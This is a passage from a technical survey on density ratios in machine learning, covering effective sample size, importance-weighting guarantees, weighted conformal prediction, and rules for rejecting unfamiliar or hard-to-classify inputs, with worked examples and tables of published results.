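*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives it by equating two variances. Let f be the quantity to average, such as a model's loss, and let μ be its mean under P. In large samples, the weighted average has variance E_Q[r²(f − μ)²]/n, which equals E_P[r(f − μ)²]/n. If r and (f − μ)² are uncorrelated under P, this is E_Q[r²] · Var_P(f)/n, since E_P[r] = E_Q[r²]. An average of n_eff target examples has variance Var_P(f)/n_eff, so

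n_eff = n/E_Q[r²].

In the hospital example, E_Q[r²] is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.12, so 1,000 records give an effective sample size of about 470. If Q is N(0, 1) and P is N(d, 1), then r(x) = e^(dx − d²/2) and E_Q[r²] = e^(d²). With 10,000 source examples, the effective sample size is therefore about 3,700 for a mean shift of 1, 180 for a shift of 2, and 1 for a shift of 3.

Small shifts in many inputs also add up. If ten independent inputs each have unit variance and a mean shift of 0.5, the exponent is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, which reduces the effective sample size to 8% of the actual one. The version of the formula for Gaussians with unequal variances gives about 42% for Menon and Ong's synthetic task, so that task was a fairly mild test.

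The effective sample size is only approximate because the derivation treats the weights as unrelated to the quantity being averaged. For the mean of x, with d = 1, the values furthest above the mean get the largest weights, and the true figure is 18% instead of 37%. A large effective sample size also doesn't show that the weights are right, since a classifier that learns nothing gives every example the same weight and an effective sample size of 100%. Enabe and Provasi use this theory to justify penalising the average squared ratio during training, which limits the variance of a weighted loss but can likewise leave more of the shift uncorrected.

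### Whether weighting is worth the variance

*Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) showed that weighting can fail even when the weights are known exactly. In its main example, source and target are both mixtures of two Gaussians in the plane, and the learner chooses among lines that touch a circle. The error fell quickly with more data when the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, but it was still close to 50% with 5,000 examples when the ratio was 0.3.

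For Gaussians, E_Q[r²] is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than 1/√2, or about 0.71, times the target's, and the two cases fall on opposite sides of this threshold. If both distributions are centred on zero and the standard deviation is 1 for the source and 10 for the target, source examples cluster near zero and the rare ones further out get very large weights. Cortes and colleagues calculate that the largest weight grows almost in proportion to the sample size, so more data does not dilute its influence.

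They also prove that E_Q[r²] controls how far weighted errors can be from true ones. If the weights have a maximum M, then for a single fixed model and m examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ weighted error + 2M·log(1/δ)/(3m) + √(2E_Q[r²]·log(1/δ)/m).

A lower bound shows that the dependence on E_Q[r²] is unavoidable. Under mild conditions, the weighted error of some model in the class is off by at least √((E_Q[r²] − 1)/(4m)) with a fixed positive probability. When the weights are unbounded but E_Q[r²] is finite, Cortes and colleagues still obtain a guarantee whose error shrinks as m^(−3/8).

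Refitting a model often doesn't require weights. Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed in 2000 that weighting matters for a parametric model when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the true function. Suppose the outcome is x², with x drawn from N(0, 1) in the source and N(1, 1) in the target. The best straight line is flat at 1 for the source and 2x for the target. With unlimited data, weighting cuts the squared error on the target from 7 to 2. A quadratic model would learn x² from either distribution, so weighting would only add variance.

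*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to kernel ridge regression, which covers models from straight lines to very flexible functions. The paper proves that the fitted function converges to the model class's best approximation of the true function under the distribution set by the weights. If the class contains the true function, the fit converges to it whatever the weights. Otherwise, even a flexible model must be trained with the target distribution's weights to reach the best approximation on that distribution.

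This helps explain the mixed results of weighting with neural networks, which are often flexible enough to come close to the true function. Gogolashvili and colleagues cite 2019 experiments by Byrd and Lipton in which the effect of weighting appeared early in training and faded once the network had separated the classes. Under label shift, the function to learn changes as well, so even flexible models need weights. *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022) found in a simulation with 200 training points that leaving out the weights raised the error for both flexible and simple models.

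Another option is to make the weights less extreme. Gogolashvili and colleagues show that capping the weights can speed up convergence if the cap is well chosen, though Cortes and colleagues warn that capping does not always help. A smoother compromise is to raise the weights to a power γ between 0 and 1. If the source and target are unit-variance Gaussians with means 0 and d, the weights r^γ turn the source into N(γd, 1), and the effective sample size is e^(−γ²d²) of the original. With d = 2, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 raises the effective sample size from 2% to 37% of the original, but centres the weighted data on 1 instead of 2. In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) avoid picking a single γ by fitting a regression for each of several values from 0 to 1 and using the data to choose how to average the fits. When the model is misspecified, their average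 does as well in large samples as the best possible average.

More unlabelled data can also help, because it improves the ratio estimate and costs less than labelled data. When the ratio is unbounded, Liu and colleagues prove that weighted regression achieves near-optimal error rates if the unlabelled sample size grows as a suitable power of the labelled sample size. The extra data reduces errors in the weights, but not the variance that even exact weights cause.

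The objection to reweighting for refitting is strong when the model is flexible and the effective sample size is small, but weaker for a simple model under a moderate shift. Evaluation is different because even a perfectly specified model makes more mistakes on some inputs than on others, so its average error depends on the input distribution.

### Prediction sets that keep their coverage

Weighted conformal prediction uses importance weights to decide how large a set of possible labels must be. Suppose a hospital wants sets that contain the true diagnosis 90% of the time. It takes past cases that the model was not trained on and gives each a score, such as 1 minus the model's probability for the true diagnosis. For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis whose score is below a threshold. (Coverage here means how often the set contains the truth, which is not the sense used for deferral.)

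Without a shift, the threshold is roughly the 90th percentile of the past scores. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* uses a weighted percentile instead and assigns the new patient's weight to an infinitely large score. Suppose the hospital has 100 past cases in the proportions of the earlier age table, with a total weight of 100, and the new patient is 70 years old, with a weight of 3. The threshold is then the lowest past score for which the cases scoring at or below it have a total weight of at least 0.9 × 103, or 92.7. With only ten past cases, whose total weight is 10, the required weight would be 0.9 × 13, or 11.7. The past cases could not reach it, so the threshold would be infinite and the set would include every possible diagnosis.

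With the true ratios, the sets have at least the promised coverage on average over possible samples of past cases. A hospital has only one sample, so the coverage it gets may be higher or lower. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, proves that this error shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√m, for m past cases, exactly when E_Q[r²] is finite, regardless of the largest possible ratio. If the scores are unrelated to the ratio, Pournaderi's formula for 90% coverage gives a standard deviation of √(0.09 · E_Q[r²]/m). With 1,000 cases, that is 0.9 percentage points without a shift, 1.6 for unit-variance Gaussians whose means are one apart, and 7.0 if the means are two apart.

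These are the figures for an unweighted sample of size n_eff. *JAWS* (2022) found the same pattern in experiments with a related method, where the smaller effective sample size explained most or all of the extra variation in coverage. When E_Q[r²] is infinite, the error shrinks more slowly as the sample grows. In one case that Pournaderi analyses, the probability of a ratio above t falls roughly as t^(−1.5), and halving the error takes about eight times as many cases.

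Estimating the ratios weakens the guarantee, because coverage then depends on how accurate the estimates are. Pournaderi shows that, for parametric ratio models such as logistic regression, a bootstrap measures the uncertainty correctly if it refits the ratio on every resample, but not if it keeps the weights fixed. Estimated weights can even make coverage less variable than the true weights do.

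Laghuvarapu and colleagues compared classifier weights with kernel mean matching on five tasks of predicting a molecule's properties. They tested on the 15% of molecules furthest from the centre of each data set. The next table gives the average gap between target and actual coverage, for targets from 50% to 90%.

| Data set | No weights | Logistic classifier | Kernel matching | Selective kernel matching |
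|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.078 | 0.065 |
| Tox21 | 0.409 | 0.073 | 0.053 | 0.015 |
| BBB-Martins | 0.424 | 0.396 | 0.319 | 0.213 |
| hERG | 0.034 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| HIV | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.087 | 0.013 |

Classifier weights helped on four data sets, greatly on Tox21 and hardly at all on BBB-Martins, but they made coverage worse on HIV. Kernel matching did better than the classifier on every data set except hERG.

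The reported cut of more than half in the coverage gap applies only to the selective version, which predicts for just half of the test molecules. Averaged over the five data sets, its gap is 55% smaller than that of the best earlier method, which weights by kernel density estimates. Without selection, the gap is 19% smaller. Selection also leaves easier inputs, yet the gap on BBB-Martins was still 0.213.

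### Evaluating a model without target labels

A flexible classifier may overfit the source examples it was trained on and give them ratios that are too low. Cross-fitting avoids this by splitting the data into, say, five parts, training the classifier on four and using it to weight the labelled examples in the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives every labelled example a weight from a classifier that was not trained on it.

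Shi and colleagues use cross-fitted weights to correct an average of predicted outcomes, as described earlier. If m̂(x) is the predicted outcome and m(x) the true expected outcome, the remaining bias is

E_Q[(r(X) − r̂(X)) · (m̂(X) − m(X))].

If every estimated ratio is 20% too low and every predicted outcome is 0.05 too high, the bias is 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01. Averaging the predictions alone would give a bias of 0.05.

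Their method handles a more complicated problem, in which a few source examples have reliable labels, more have cheap substitute labels, and the target examples have none. It estimates how well a model trained on the substitute labels would predict reliable labels in the target. In simulations with estimated ratios, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 93% to 96% of the time, compared with only 10% to 30% for intervals from the uncorrected predictions.

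Shi and colleagues also tested it on two real data sets, hiding the target labels until the analysis was complete. They estimated the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On census records from California, the task was to predict whether someone's income exceeded $50,000, using 447 people with true labels and 552 with labels from a language model. They created the shift by sampling different ages into each group. The uncorrected estimate was 0.707 and the corrected estimate was 0.866, compared with 0.855 when calculated from the hidden labels.

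The other data set, Chatbot Arena, records which of two chatbot answers people prefer, and its data shifted naturally over time. The corrected estimate was 0.848, with a 95% interval from 0.814 to 0.881, and the uncorrected one was 0.051 lower, at about 0.797. Measured against the later human preferences, two versions of the fitted model scored 0.810 and 0.812. Shi and colleagues point out that their method estimates the performance of an idealised model trained on unlimited data, so its estimates need not exactly match the scores of fitted models. Even so, the corrected estimate was further from the observed scores than the uncorrected one.

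## Rejecting inputs that are unfamiliar or hard to classify

Importance weights cannot make up for inputs that the training distribution never produces. If a model trained on chest X-rays receives a picture of a knee, no weighting of the chest X-rays will show how it performs on knees, so it is safer for the model to decline to make a prediction. It should also decline chest X-rays that it is likely to misread. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive one rule that does both.

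Inliers are inputs from the training distribution Q, and outliers are all other inputs, with distribution P. The density ratio r(x) = p(x)/q(x) is therefore high where outliers are common relative to inliers.

### The optimal rule

The aim is to choose a classifier h and a rejection rule that minimise

(1 − c_in − c_out) · Q[kept and h(X) ≠ Y] + c_in · Q[rejected] + c_out · P[kept].

Here c_in is the penalty for rejecting an inlier, c_out is the penalty for keeping an outlier, and the remaining weight is the penalty for misclassifying an inlier that the rule keeps.

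As with Chow's rule, the best choice can be found separately at each input. Let t(x) be the top class probability for an inlier at x. Rejecting x adds c_in · q(x) to the objective. Keeping it and predicting the likeliest label adds (1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − t(x)) · q(x) for the possible error, plus c_out · p(x) for the possible outlier. Dividing both by q(x) gives the rule: reject x when

(1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − t(x)) + c_out · r(x) > c_in.

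Where q(x) is zero, rejecting costs nothing, so the rule always rejects.

Two older rules are special cases of this one. If c_out is zero, the ratio term vanishes and the rule rejects when 1 − t(x) exceeds c_in/(1 − c_in), which is Chow's rule. If c_in + c_out = 1, misclassification has no penalty and the rule rejects when r(x) exceeds c_in/c_out, which is pure outlier detection.

When both costs are 0.2, the rule becomes 0.6 · (1 − t(x)) + 0.2 · r(x) > 0.2, which simplifies to r(x) > 3t(x) − 2.

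| Top class probability | Reject when the ratio exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Below 0.667 | Always reject |

An input with a top probability of 0.9 and a ratio of 0.8 would pass a confidence threshold of 0.667, but this rule rejects it.

### Why the ordering of the ratios is not enough

The rule adds the ratio to another quantity, so it depends on the ratio's value. If all the estimated ratios are three times too large, the sum can rank two inputs in the wrong order, and no threshold can correct that.

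If the estimated ratio is too large by a factor of three, someone with a validation set of known outliers could correct for this by reducing the ratio's weight to a third. Changing the weight would not correct a nonlinear error, such as the square root introduced by using the wrong link function.

The rule still requires less accuracy from the ratio estimate than reweighting does, because it rejects every input whose ratio is above c_in/c_out, however confident the model is. With both costs at 0.2, that limit is 1, so the estimate has to be accurate only between 0 and 1. Confusing a ratio of 100 with one of 10,000 doesn't change the decision.

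### Confidence thresholds and unseen classes

The simplest alternative is to reject inputs whose highest class probability is low, without using the ratio. This can fail badly when the outliers belong to a class missing from the training data.

A model trained on cats and dogs may also receive pictures of foxes. If a picture has a 90% chance of showing a fox, 9.5% a dog and 0.5% a cat, even a perfectly trained model gives dog 9.5/10, or 95%, because it can divide its probability only between cat and dog. Another picture might show a blurred pet that is certainly not a fox and has a 55% chance of being a dog. A confidence threshold of 0.8 accepts the first picture and rejects the second, which is the wrong way round if the only aim is to reject foxes.

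In general, let u(x) be the probability of the unseen class. The model's probability for a known class is the true probability divided by 1 − u(x), and this division hides u(x). The density ratio keeps it. If the unseen class makes up a share π of all inputs, then

r(x) = u(x)/(1 − u(x)) · (1 − π)/π.

Narasimhan and colleagues give an example in which all the known classes are equally likely at every input. With ten known classes, the top probability is always 0.1, whether the chance of the unseen class is 1% or 99%. A confidence threshold therefore rejects either everything or nothing. (The threshold inequality in the printed example is reversed.) They also show that thresholding the largest raw score, before it is converted to a probability, can fail in the same way, because that score contains no information about the outliers either.

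### Learning the label probabilities and the ratio

The rule needs estimates of t(x) and r(x). With samples of both inliers and outliers, one can learn them by minimising the sum of two losses. The first is an ordinary multi-class loss on the labelled inliers. The second is a binary loss that trains a scorer s to tell inliers, labelled +1 here, from outliers, labelled −1:

E_Q[ℓ_label(Y, f(X))] + E_Q[ℓ(+1, s(X))] + E_P[ℓ(−1, s(X))].

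Both losses must be strictly proper composite losses. With logistic loss for the binary part, e^(−s(x)) estimates r(x). This estimate needs no correction for sample sizes because the formula gives inliers and outliers equal total weight.

Narasimhan and colleagues call this the decoupled loss because f and s are separate outputs, although they may share the network's features. They also propose a coupled loss, which adds a "reject" class to the classifier. The coupled loss contains the costs c_in and c_out, so changing them requires retraining, whereas with the decoupled loss they are used only when the rule is applied.

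A clean sample of outliers is rarely available. It is easier to record the inputs that a deployed model receives, which are an unlabelled mixture of inliers and outliers. If a share κ of the mixture consists of inliers, its density is κq(x) + (1 − κ)p(x). A scorer trained with the mixture in place of the outliers therefore estimates

mixture ratio = κ + (1 − κ) · r(x),

which gives r(x) = (mixture ratio − κ)/(1 − κ).

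With a mixture ratio of 1.2 and an inlier share κ of 0.3, the corrected ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. If the inlier share is 0.9 instead, the corrected ratio is 3. The correction divides any error in the mixture ratio by 1 − κ, so at an inlier share of 0.9 an error of 0.05 becomes an error of 0.5.

The full procedure has five steps.

1. Train f and s on the labelled inliers and the unlabelled mixture.
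2. Convert f's scores to label probabilities and take the largest as t(x).
3. Average e^(−s(x)) over examples that are certainly inliers, to estimate κ.
4. Use κ to convert each mixture ratio into an estimate of r(x).
5. Put both estimates into the rule with the chosen costs.

The third step works because the mixture ratio equals κ wherever outliers have zero density. Narasimhan and colleagues' experiments used a random sample of inliers for this step, which is safe only if outliers never resemble inliers. If outliers can occur everywhere inliers do, and nowhere else, the true mixture ratio averages one over random inliers, whatever κ is. The estimated κ would then be close to one, and the correction would divide by almost zero.

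Users may prefer to limit the share of inputs rejected rather than set two costs. The estimates from one training run work for any limit, since only the costs have to be searched over. The search also requires the share of inliers among the inputs seen in deployment. Changing the limit changes both the threshold and the weight on the density ratio.

### How estimation errors affect the rule

Let η_in(x) = q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)) be the probability that an input drawn from equal numbers of inliers and outliers is an inlier. Narasimhan and colleagues bound the extra cost of using estimates instead of the true quantities:

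extra cost ≤ 2 · E[Σ_y |Pr(y | x) − P̂r(y | x)| + 2 · |η_in(x) − η̂_in(x)|],

where the average is over the equal mixture. (The printed version also sums the second term over the labels, which the argument does not require.) The reasoning is that the learned rule takes the cheapest option according to the estimated costs. Its loss at an input is therefore at most the error in the estimated cost of the option it chose plus the error for the option it should have chosen.

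The bound measures errors in the ratio on the probability scale, where errors at large ratios have little effect. By contrast, estimating a ratio of 0.5 when the true ratio is 1 changes η_in by 0.17.

Training on the decoupled loss reduces both errors. With logistic loss, for example, the average error in η_in is at most the square root of half the excess loss, so an excess of 0.0008 guarantees an average error of 0.02 or less. The guarantee for the rule is looser. If that error is 0.02 and the errors in the label probabilities add up to 0.05 per input, the guarantee allows an extra cost of up to 0.18, which is close to the 0.2 cost of rejecting every input in the example with both costs at 0.2.

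### The 2023 image experiments

Narasimhan and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with equal numbers of inliers and outliers in each test. They tried two ways of estimating the ratio. One used the decoupled loss with a mixture of inliers and outliers. The other replaced the ratio with an off-the-shelf outlier score computed from inliers alone.

The next table compares these with a plain confidence threshold and with SIRC, a 2022 heuristic by Xia and Bouganis that multiplies a confidence term by an outlier term. Each figure is the penalty per kept input, averaged over all possible rejection rates, where each outlier kept adds 0.75 and each inlier misclassified adds 0.25. Lower figures are better. SIRC and the third method both use the size of the network's internal features as the outlier score.

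| Training outliers | Test outliers | Confidence | SIRC | Rule, off-the-shelf score | Rule, learned ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | House numbers | 0.318 | 0.295 | 0.223 | 0.289 |
| Random images | Places | 0.337 | 0.330 | 0.286 | 0.305 |
| Random images | Resized scenes | 0.392 | 0.387 | 0.294 | 0.187 |
| Random images | Textures | 0.350 | 0.325 | 0.241 | 0.249 |
| Same as test | House numbers | 0.313 | 0.254 | 0.196 | 0.221 |
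| Same as test | Places | 0.287 | 0.257 | 0.210 | 0.199 |
| Same as test | Resized scenes | 0.300 | 0.276 | 0.223 | 0.215 |
| Same as test | Textures | 0.402 | 0.378 | 0.318 | 0.218 |

When the training outliers were random images, the learned ratio did worse than this off-the-shelf score on four of the five test sets, probably because the classifier had learned the ratio for outliers unlike those in the test sets. When training and test outliers came from the same source, the learned ratio outperformed every other method on five of seven test sets, even though outliers made up only 10% of the training mixture.

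Better outlier detection did not always lead to a lower joint cost. One method trained on outliers ranked a random outlier from the LSUN scenes above a random inlier 90.5% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the rule's off-the-shelf score. Its joint cost was higher, at 0.246 against 0.226, although the two measurements used different training mixtures. Narasimhan and colleagues explain that such methods reject inputs based on the density ratio alone, without accounting for likely misclassifications.

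The results on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, depended heavily on the outlier score in a test without training outliers. With a residual score, which measures the part of an image's features that is unusual for the training data, the rule was the best method on five of eight outlier sets and worse than plain confidence on the other three. With the feature-size score that had done well on CIFAR-100, it was worse than plain confidence on all eight.

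Confidence can fail on unseen classes, but a poor substitute for the density ratio can do worse. In one test, the model trained on 40 of the CIFAR-100 classes, and the other 60 supplied the outliers. Plain confidence had a cost of 0.262, compared with 0.290 and 0.309 for two versions of the additive rule.

### What later work changed

Off-the-shelf scores are limited because no algorithm can reliably learn a near-optimal rule from inliers alone without assumptions about the distributions, as Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) prove in *SCOD*. Such an algorithm returns the same rule wherever the outliers lie, so the rule is bad for some outlier distribution. Their method, like the decoupled loss, learns the density ratio from an unlabelled mixture. Unlabelled test data can also help without a density ratio. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) show this for sequences of actions,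 where the learner stops once policies that fit the training data disagree.

Franc and colleagues also derive an additive rule from a different requirement, that the model must keep at least a share τ of the inliers. The score is

1 − t(x) + (ατ/(1 − α)) · r(x),

where α is the relative cost of keeping outliers. With α = 0.5 and τ = 0.9, the ratio has a weight of 0.9. This version does not depend on how common outliers are in use, which is usually unknown and may change.

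*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) retested the methods and did not reproduce the large gains on CIFAR-100. The comparison used OpenOOD, a standard benchmark that separates near outliers, which resemble the training images, from far ones. It gave equal weight to misclassified inliers and outliers that were not rejected. The figures below are again areas under a curve of error against coverage, so lower is better.

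| Method | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.203 | 0.368 | 0.241 | 0.098 |
| Additive rule, feature size | 0.203 | 0.368 | 0.244 | 0.102 |
| Additive rule, residual | 0.199 | 0.357 | 0.245 | 0.103 |
| Two thresholds, best outlier score | 0.196 | 0.313 | 0.226 | 0.077 |

Equal costs do not fully explain the difference from 2023. When Narasimhan and colleagues used equal costs, the rule with the feature-size score still beat confidence on all five CIFAR-100 test sets, for example with 0.237 against 0.261 on house numbers. The scale of the outlier score may be part of the explanation. The additive rule uses one divided by this score, so if the score is large, that term is close to zero and the rule depends almost entirely on confidence. The first two rows of the table would then be nearly identical, as they are on CIFAR-100.

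The last row is the alternative that Li and colleagues propose. It keeps an input only if its confidence passes one threshold and its outlier score passes another. Each threshold depends only on the ordering of its own score, so neither score needs a meaningful scale. But two separate thresholds cannot trade one risk against the other. For example, with both costs at 0.2, thresholds of 0.8 on confidence and 0.7 on the ratio would keep an input with values of 0.8 and 0.6, which the optimal rule rejects, and would reject one with values of 1.0 and 0.9, which the optimal rule keeps.

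The figures in that row are also optimistic, because the metric uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data. In a fairer test, Li and colleagues chose the thresholds using one set of outliers and applied them to another. The F1 score, which balances the accuracy of the kept predictions against the share of inliers kept and classified correctly, was 26.0 with two thresholds, 24.4 with confidence alone and 24.9 with the outlier score alone. The best two thresholds for the test data would have given 31.9, so choosing them on different outliers lowered F1 more than switching to a single score did.

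A single score avoids the problem of combining scales. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that recalibrating such a score with an increasing function does little to improve rejection, because it rarely changes the ranking. But recalibrating only one of the two terms in the additive rule can change which inputs it rejects.

*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) replaces both terms with a single density ratio, the density of correctly classified inputs divided by that of misclassified inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis tests, rejecting inputs whose ratio falls below a threshold keeps the fewest wrong predictions for any given share of correct predictions rejected. Any increasing transformation of the ratio works equally well, so this method only requires ranking inputs by the ratio.

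This does not make the additive rule's requirement disappear. Suppose a share κ of inputs are inliers and every prediction on an outlier counts as wrong. The odds that a prediction is wrong are then

[1 − t(x) + ((1 − κ)/κ) · r(x)]/t(x),

so anyone who builds the new ratio from the old parts still needs the value of r(x). The requirement goes away only if one estimates the new ratio, or its ordering, directly from examples of correct and wrong predictions. Those examples must then include the relevant outliers, in proportions that reflect how common and how costly they are.

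Heng and Soh estimate the ordering from distances. One of their scores is high when an input's features are closer to training examples that the model classified correctly than to ones it got wrong. Their main tests use familiar classes in unfamiliar styles, such as sketches of ImageNet objects. With a version of the image model CLIP, the average error over all coverage levels and seven data sets was 0.084 for plain confidence, 0.057 for the gap between the model's two highest raw scores, and 0.050 for that gap combined with the distance score. The combination is a weighted sum, so the scores' scales matter again, and they choose the weight so that neither score dominates.

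## Rejecting by comparing the data with a distribution the model handles well

Heng and Soh's ratio compares the inputs a model gets right with the inputs it gets wrong. In 2024, Soen and colleagues proposed comparing the data with an ideal distribution, which reweights the data so that the model has a low loss. Let Q be the distribution of inputs in the data and P the ideal distribution. The density ratio r(x) = p(x)/q(x) is high where the model does well, and the rule rejects inputs whose ratio is low.

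### The ideal distribution

The trained model h stays fixed, and L_h(x) is again its expected loss at x. The ideal distribution is the P that minimises

E_P[L_h(X)] + λ · D(P, Q),

where D is a divergence between the two distributions and λ is a positive number. Without the second term, P would put all its probability on the inputs with the lowest loss. A larger λ keeps P closer to the data.

This is a graded version of ordinary rejection. The first term equals E_Q[r(X) · L_h(X)] by the importance-weighting identity. Soen and colleagues point out that if r could only be 0 or 1, and the penalty were c for every input with r = 0, the objective would be the usual one for rejection, except that r must average one over the data.

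### The Kullback–Leibler solution and Chow's rule

With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the penalty is λ · E_P[log(p(X)/q(X))]. Consider the distribution

p*(x) = q(x) · e^(−L_h(x)/λ)/Z, where Z = E_Q[e^(−L_h(X)/λ)].

Taking logs gives L_h(x) = −λ log(p*(x)/q(x)) − λ log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels q and leaves

λ · KL(P ‖ P*) − λ log Z.

The second term does not depend on P, and the first is zero only when P = P*. The ideal distribution is therefore P*, and

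r(x) = e^(−L_h(x)/λ)/Z.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the data distribution as the prior and e^(−L_h(x)/λ) as the likelihood.

The rule rejects x when r(x) ≤ τ. Taking logs again turns this into

L_h(x) ≥ −λ log(τZ),

which is Chow's rule with the cost c = −λ log(τZ). To apply a particular cost, set τ = e^(−c/λ)/Z.

Suppose there are two equally likely inputs, with expected losses of 0.1 and 0.4, and λ = 1. The last column uses the chi-squared divergence, defined below.

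| Expected loss | e^(−loss) | Kullback–Leibler ratio | Chi-squared ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.670 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The average loss is 0.25 on the data and about 0.23 on the ideal distribution. For a cost of 0.3, the threshold on the Kullback–Leibler ratio is 0.94, so the rule rejects only the second input. Lowering λ to 0.1 spreads the ratios to 1.91 and 0.09, but the threshold for the same cost falls to 0.26, so the rule still rejects only the second input.

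Reversing the sign of the loss gives the reweighting on which the model does worst. Researchers in distributionally robust optimisation train models against such worst cases. In the example with λ = 1, the reversal swaps the two ratios.

### Why the choice of divergence matters little

For the chi-squared divergence, take the penalty to be ½E_Q[(r(X) − 1)²]. Setting the derivative to zero at each input, and choosing the constant so that r averages one, gives

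r(x) = 1 + (E_Q[L_h(X)] − L_h(x))/λ.

This holds if λ is larger than the gap between the highest loss and the average loss. Otherwise some ratios would be negative, so the solution sets them to zero and adjusts the constant.

Both divergences belong to a family indexed by α, with Kullback–Leibler at α = 1 and chi-squared at α = 3. For any α above 1, Soen and colleagues derive

r(x) = [(α − 1)/2 · (b − L_h(x)/λ)]^(2/(α − 1)),

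where b makes the ratios average one and r(x) is zero wherever the bracket is negative.

The two ratios in the example agree because e^(−u) is close to 1 − u when u is small, and the losses differ by only 0.3. Soen and colleagues make the more general point that these divergences behave alike when the two distributions are similar. Even when the ratios differ, every ratio in the family falls as L_h rises, so they all put the inputs in the same order. A user who tunes the threshold for a given coverage therefore rejects the same inputs whichever ratio they use.

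The exception is a tie at zero. With λ = 0.1, the chi-squared ratios in the example become 2 and 0. A rare third input with a loss of 0.8 would also have a ratio of 0, so no threshold could reject it without also rejecting the input with a loss of 0.4. A threshold on the Kullback–Leibler ratio could still separate these two inputs.

This use of the density ratio therefore needs only the ordering of inputs, which L_h already gives. The density q(x) cancels, so a rare input and a common one with the same expected loss get the same ratio. Estimating the expected loss is the difficult part.

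### Estimating the loss from the model's own probabilities

Soen and colleagues calculate the ratio from the label probabilities the model already produces, rather than training a classifier to separate two samples. The calculation has four steps.

1. Calibrate the model by temperature scaling, which divides all its raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities.
2. Estimate L_h(x) by averaging the loss over the labels, with the model's own probabilities as weights.
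3. Average e^(−L_h(x)/λ) over a sample to estimate Z. For α above 1, find b by a numerical search instead.
4. Reject x when the estimated ratio is at most τ.

With log loss, the estimate in the second step is the entropy of the model's probabilities. With zero-one loss, it is 1 minus the top probability. The choice of loss can matter more than the choice of divergence, because it can change the order in which inputs are rejected. Suppose a model gives three labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 for picture A, and 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 for picture B. The entropy is 0.67 for A and 0.82 for B, so a rule based on log loss rejects B first. If the probabilities are right, A has a 40% chance of being misclassified and B has a 30% chance, so a rule based on zero-one loss rejects A first.

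Errors in the model's probabilities also affect this method. In the earlier example, where the model predicts 0.9 but the true probability is 0.75, the expected log loss is 0.65, but the estimate from the model's own probabilities is 0.33. With a rejection cost of 0.6, the estimated rule keeps an input that Chow's rule rejects.

Temperature scaling can correct a model that is overconfident overall, but not one that is overconfident on blurry scans and underconfident on sharp ones. With only two classes, it does not change the order of the inputs by entropy. It also does not help with unfamiliar inputs. The cat-and-dog model gives the probable fox a 95% probability of being a dog, so the entropy is only 0.20 and the rule keeps it.

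Soen and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated ratio shrinks at a rate of 1/√N with N examples, but they assume that the expected loss L_h is known, so the proof covers only the error in Z or b. For the Kullback–Leibler ratio, an error in Z multiplies every ratio by the same factor, and tuning the threshold corrects this. The guarantee doesn't cover errors in the label probabilities, which are the ones that can put inputs in the wrong order.

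They list this reliance on the model's probabilities as a limitation. It also makes the method hard to use for regression, where the expected squared error of the best predictor is the variance of the outcome at x, which few regression models estimate.

As an alternative, they tried to learn the ratio directly by training a neural network on the objective that defines the ideal distribution, which needs only labelled examples and the model's losses on them, not label probabilities. The attempt failed. One difficulty is that the normalising constant changes with every update to the network and has to be re-estimated. They also suspected that their networks were too small.

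### The 2024 experiments

The published version of the paper tests the method on six data sets. HAR contains smartphone measurements of human activity, and Gas Drift contains readings from chemical sensors. The other four are image sets: handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10), scans of organs (OrganMNIST) and scans of the retina (OctMNIST). Each data set has a clean version and one with 25% of the training labels flipped. The test labels are always clean.

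Soen and colleagues used log loss, λ = 1 and 50 thresholds between 0 and 1, and compared their method with four baselines. One is a two-stage method that also adds a rejector to a trained model. The other three train a new model together with its rejection rule. One of them reduces the problem to cost-sensitive classification, and the other two add a "reject" class to the labels, using different losses.

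The next table gives each method's accuracy, in per cent, on the inputs it kept when the target coverage was 80%. The last column shows the best of the three retrained models in each row.

| Data set | No rejection | Kullback–Leibler ratio | Two-stage rejector | Best retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR, clean | 97.38 | 99.93 | 98.86 | 99.58 |
| Gas Drift, clean | 94.10 | 99.16 | 98.12 | 98.68 |
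| MNIST, clean | 98.55 | 99.93 | 99.18 | 99.95 |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 90.20 | 97.22 | 91.40 | 95.45 |
| OrganMNIST, clean | 89.10 | 96.55 | 93.79 | 94.49 |
| OctMNIST, clean | 91.93 | 97.08 | 93.43 | 95.40 |
| HAR, noisy | 96.51 | 98.56 | 97.22 | 98.85 |
| Gas Drift, noisy | 93.84 | 97.30 | 95.87 | 99.02 |
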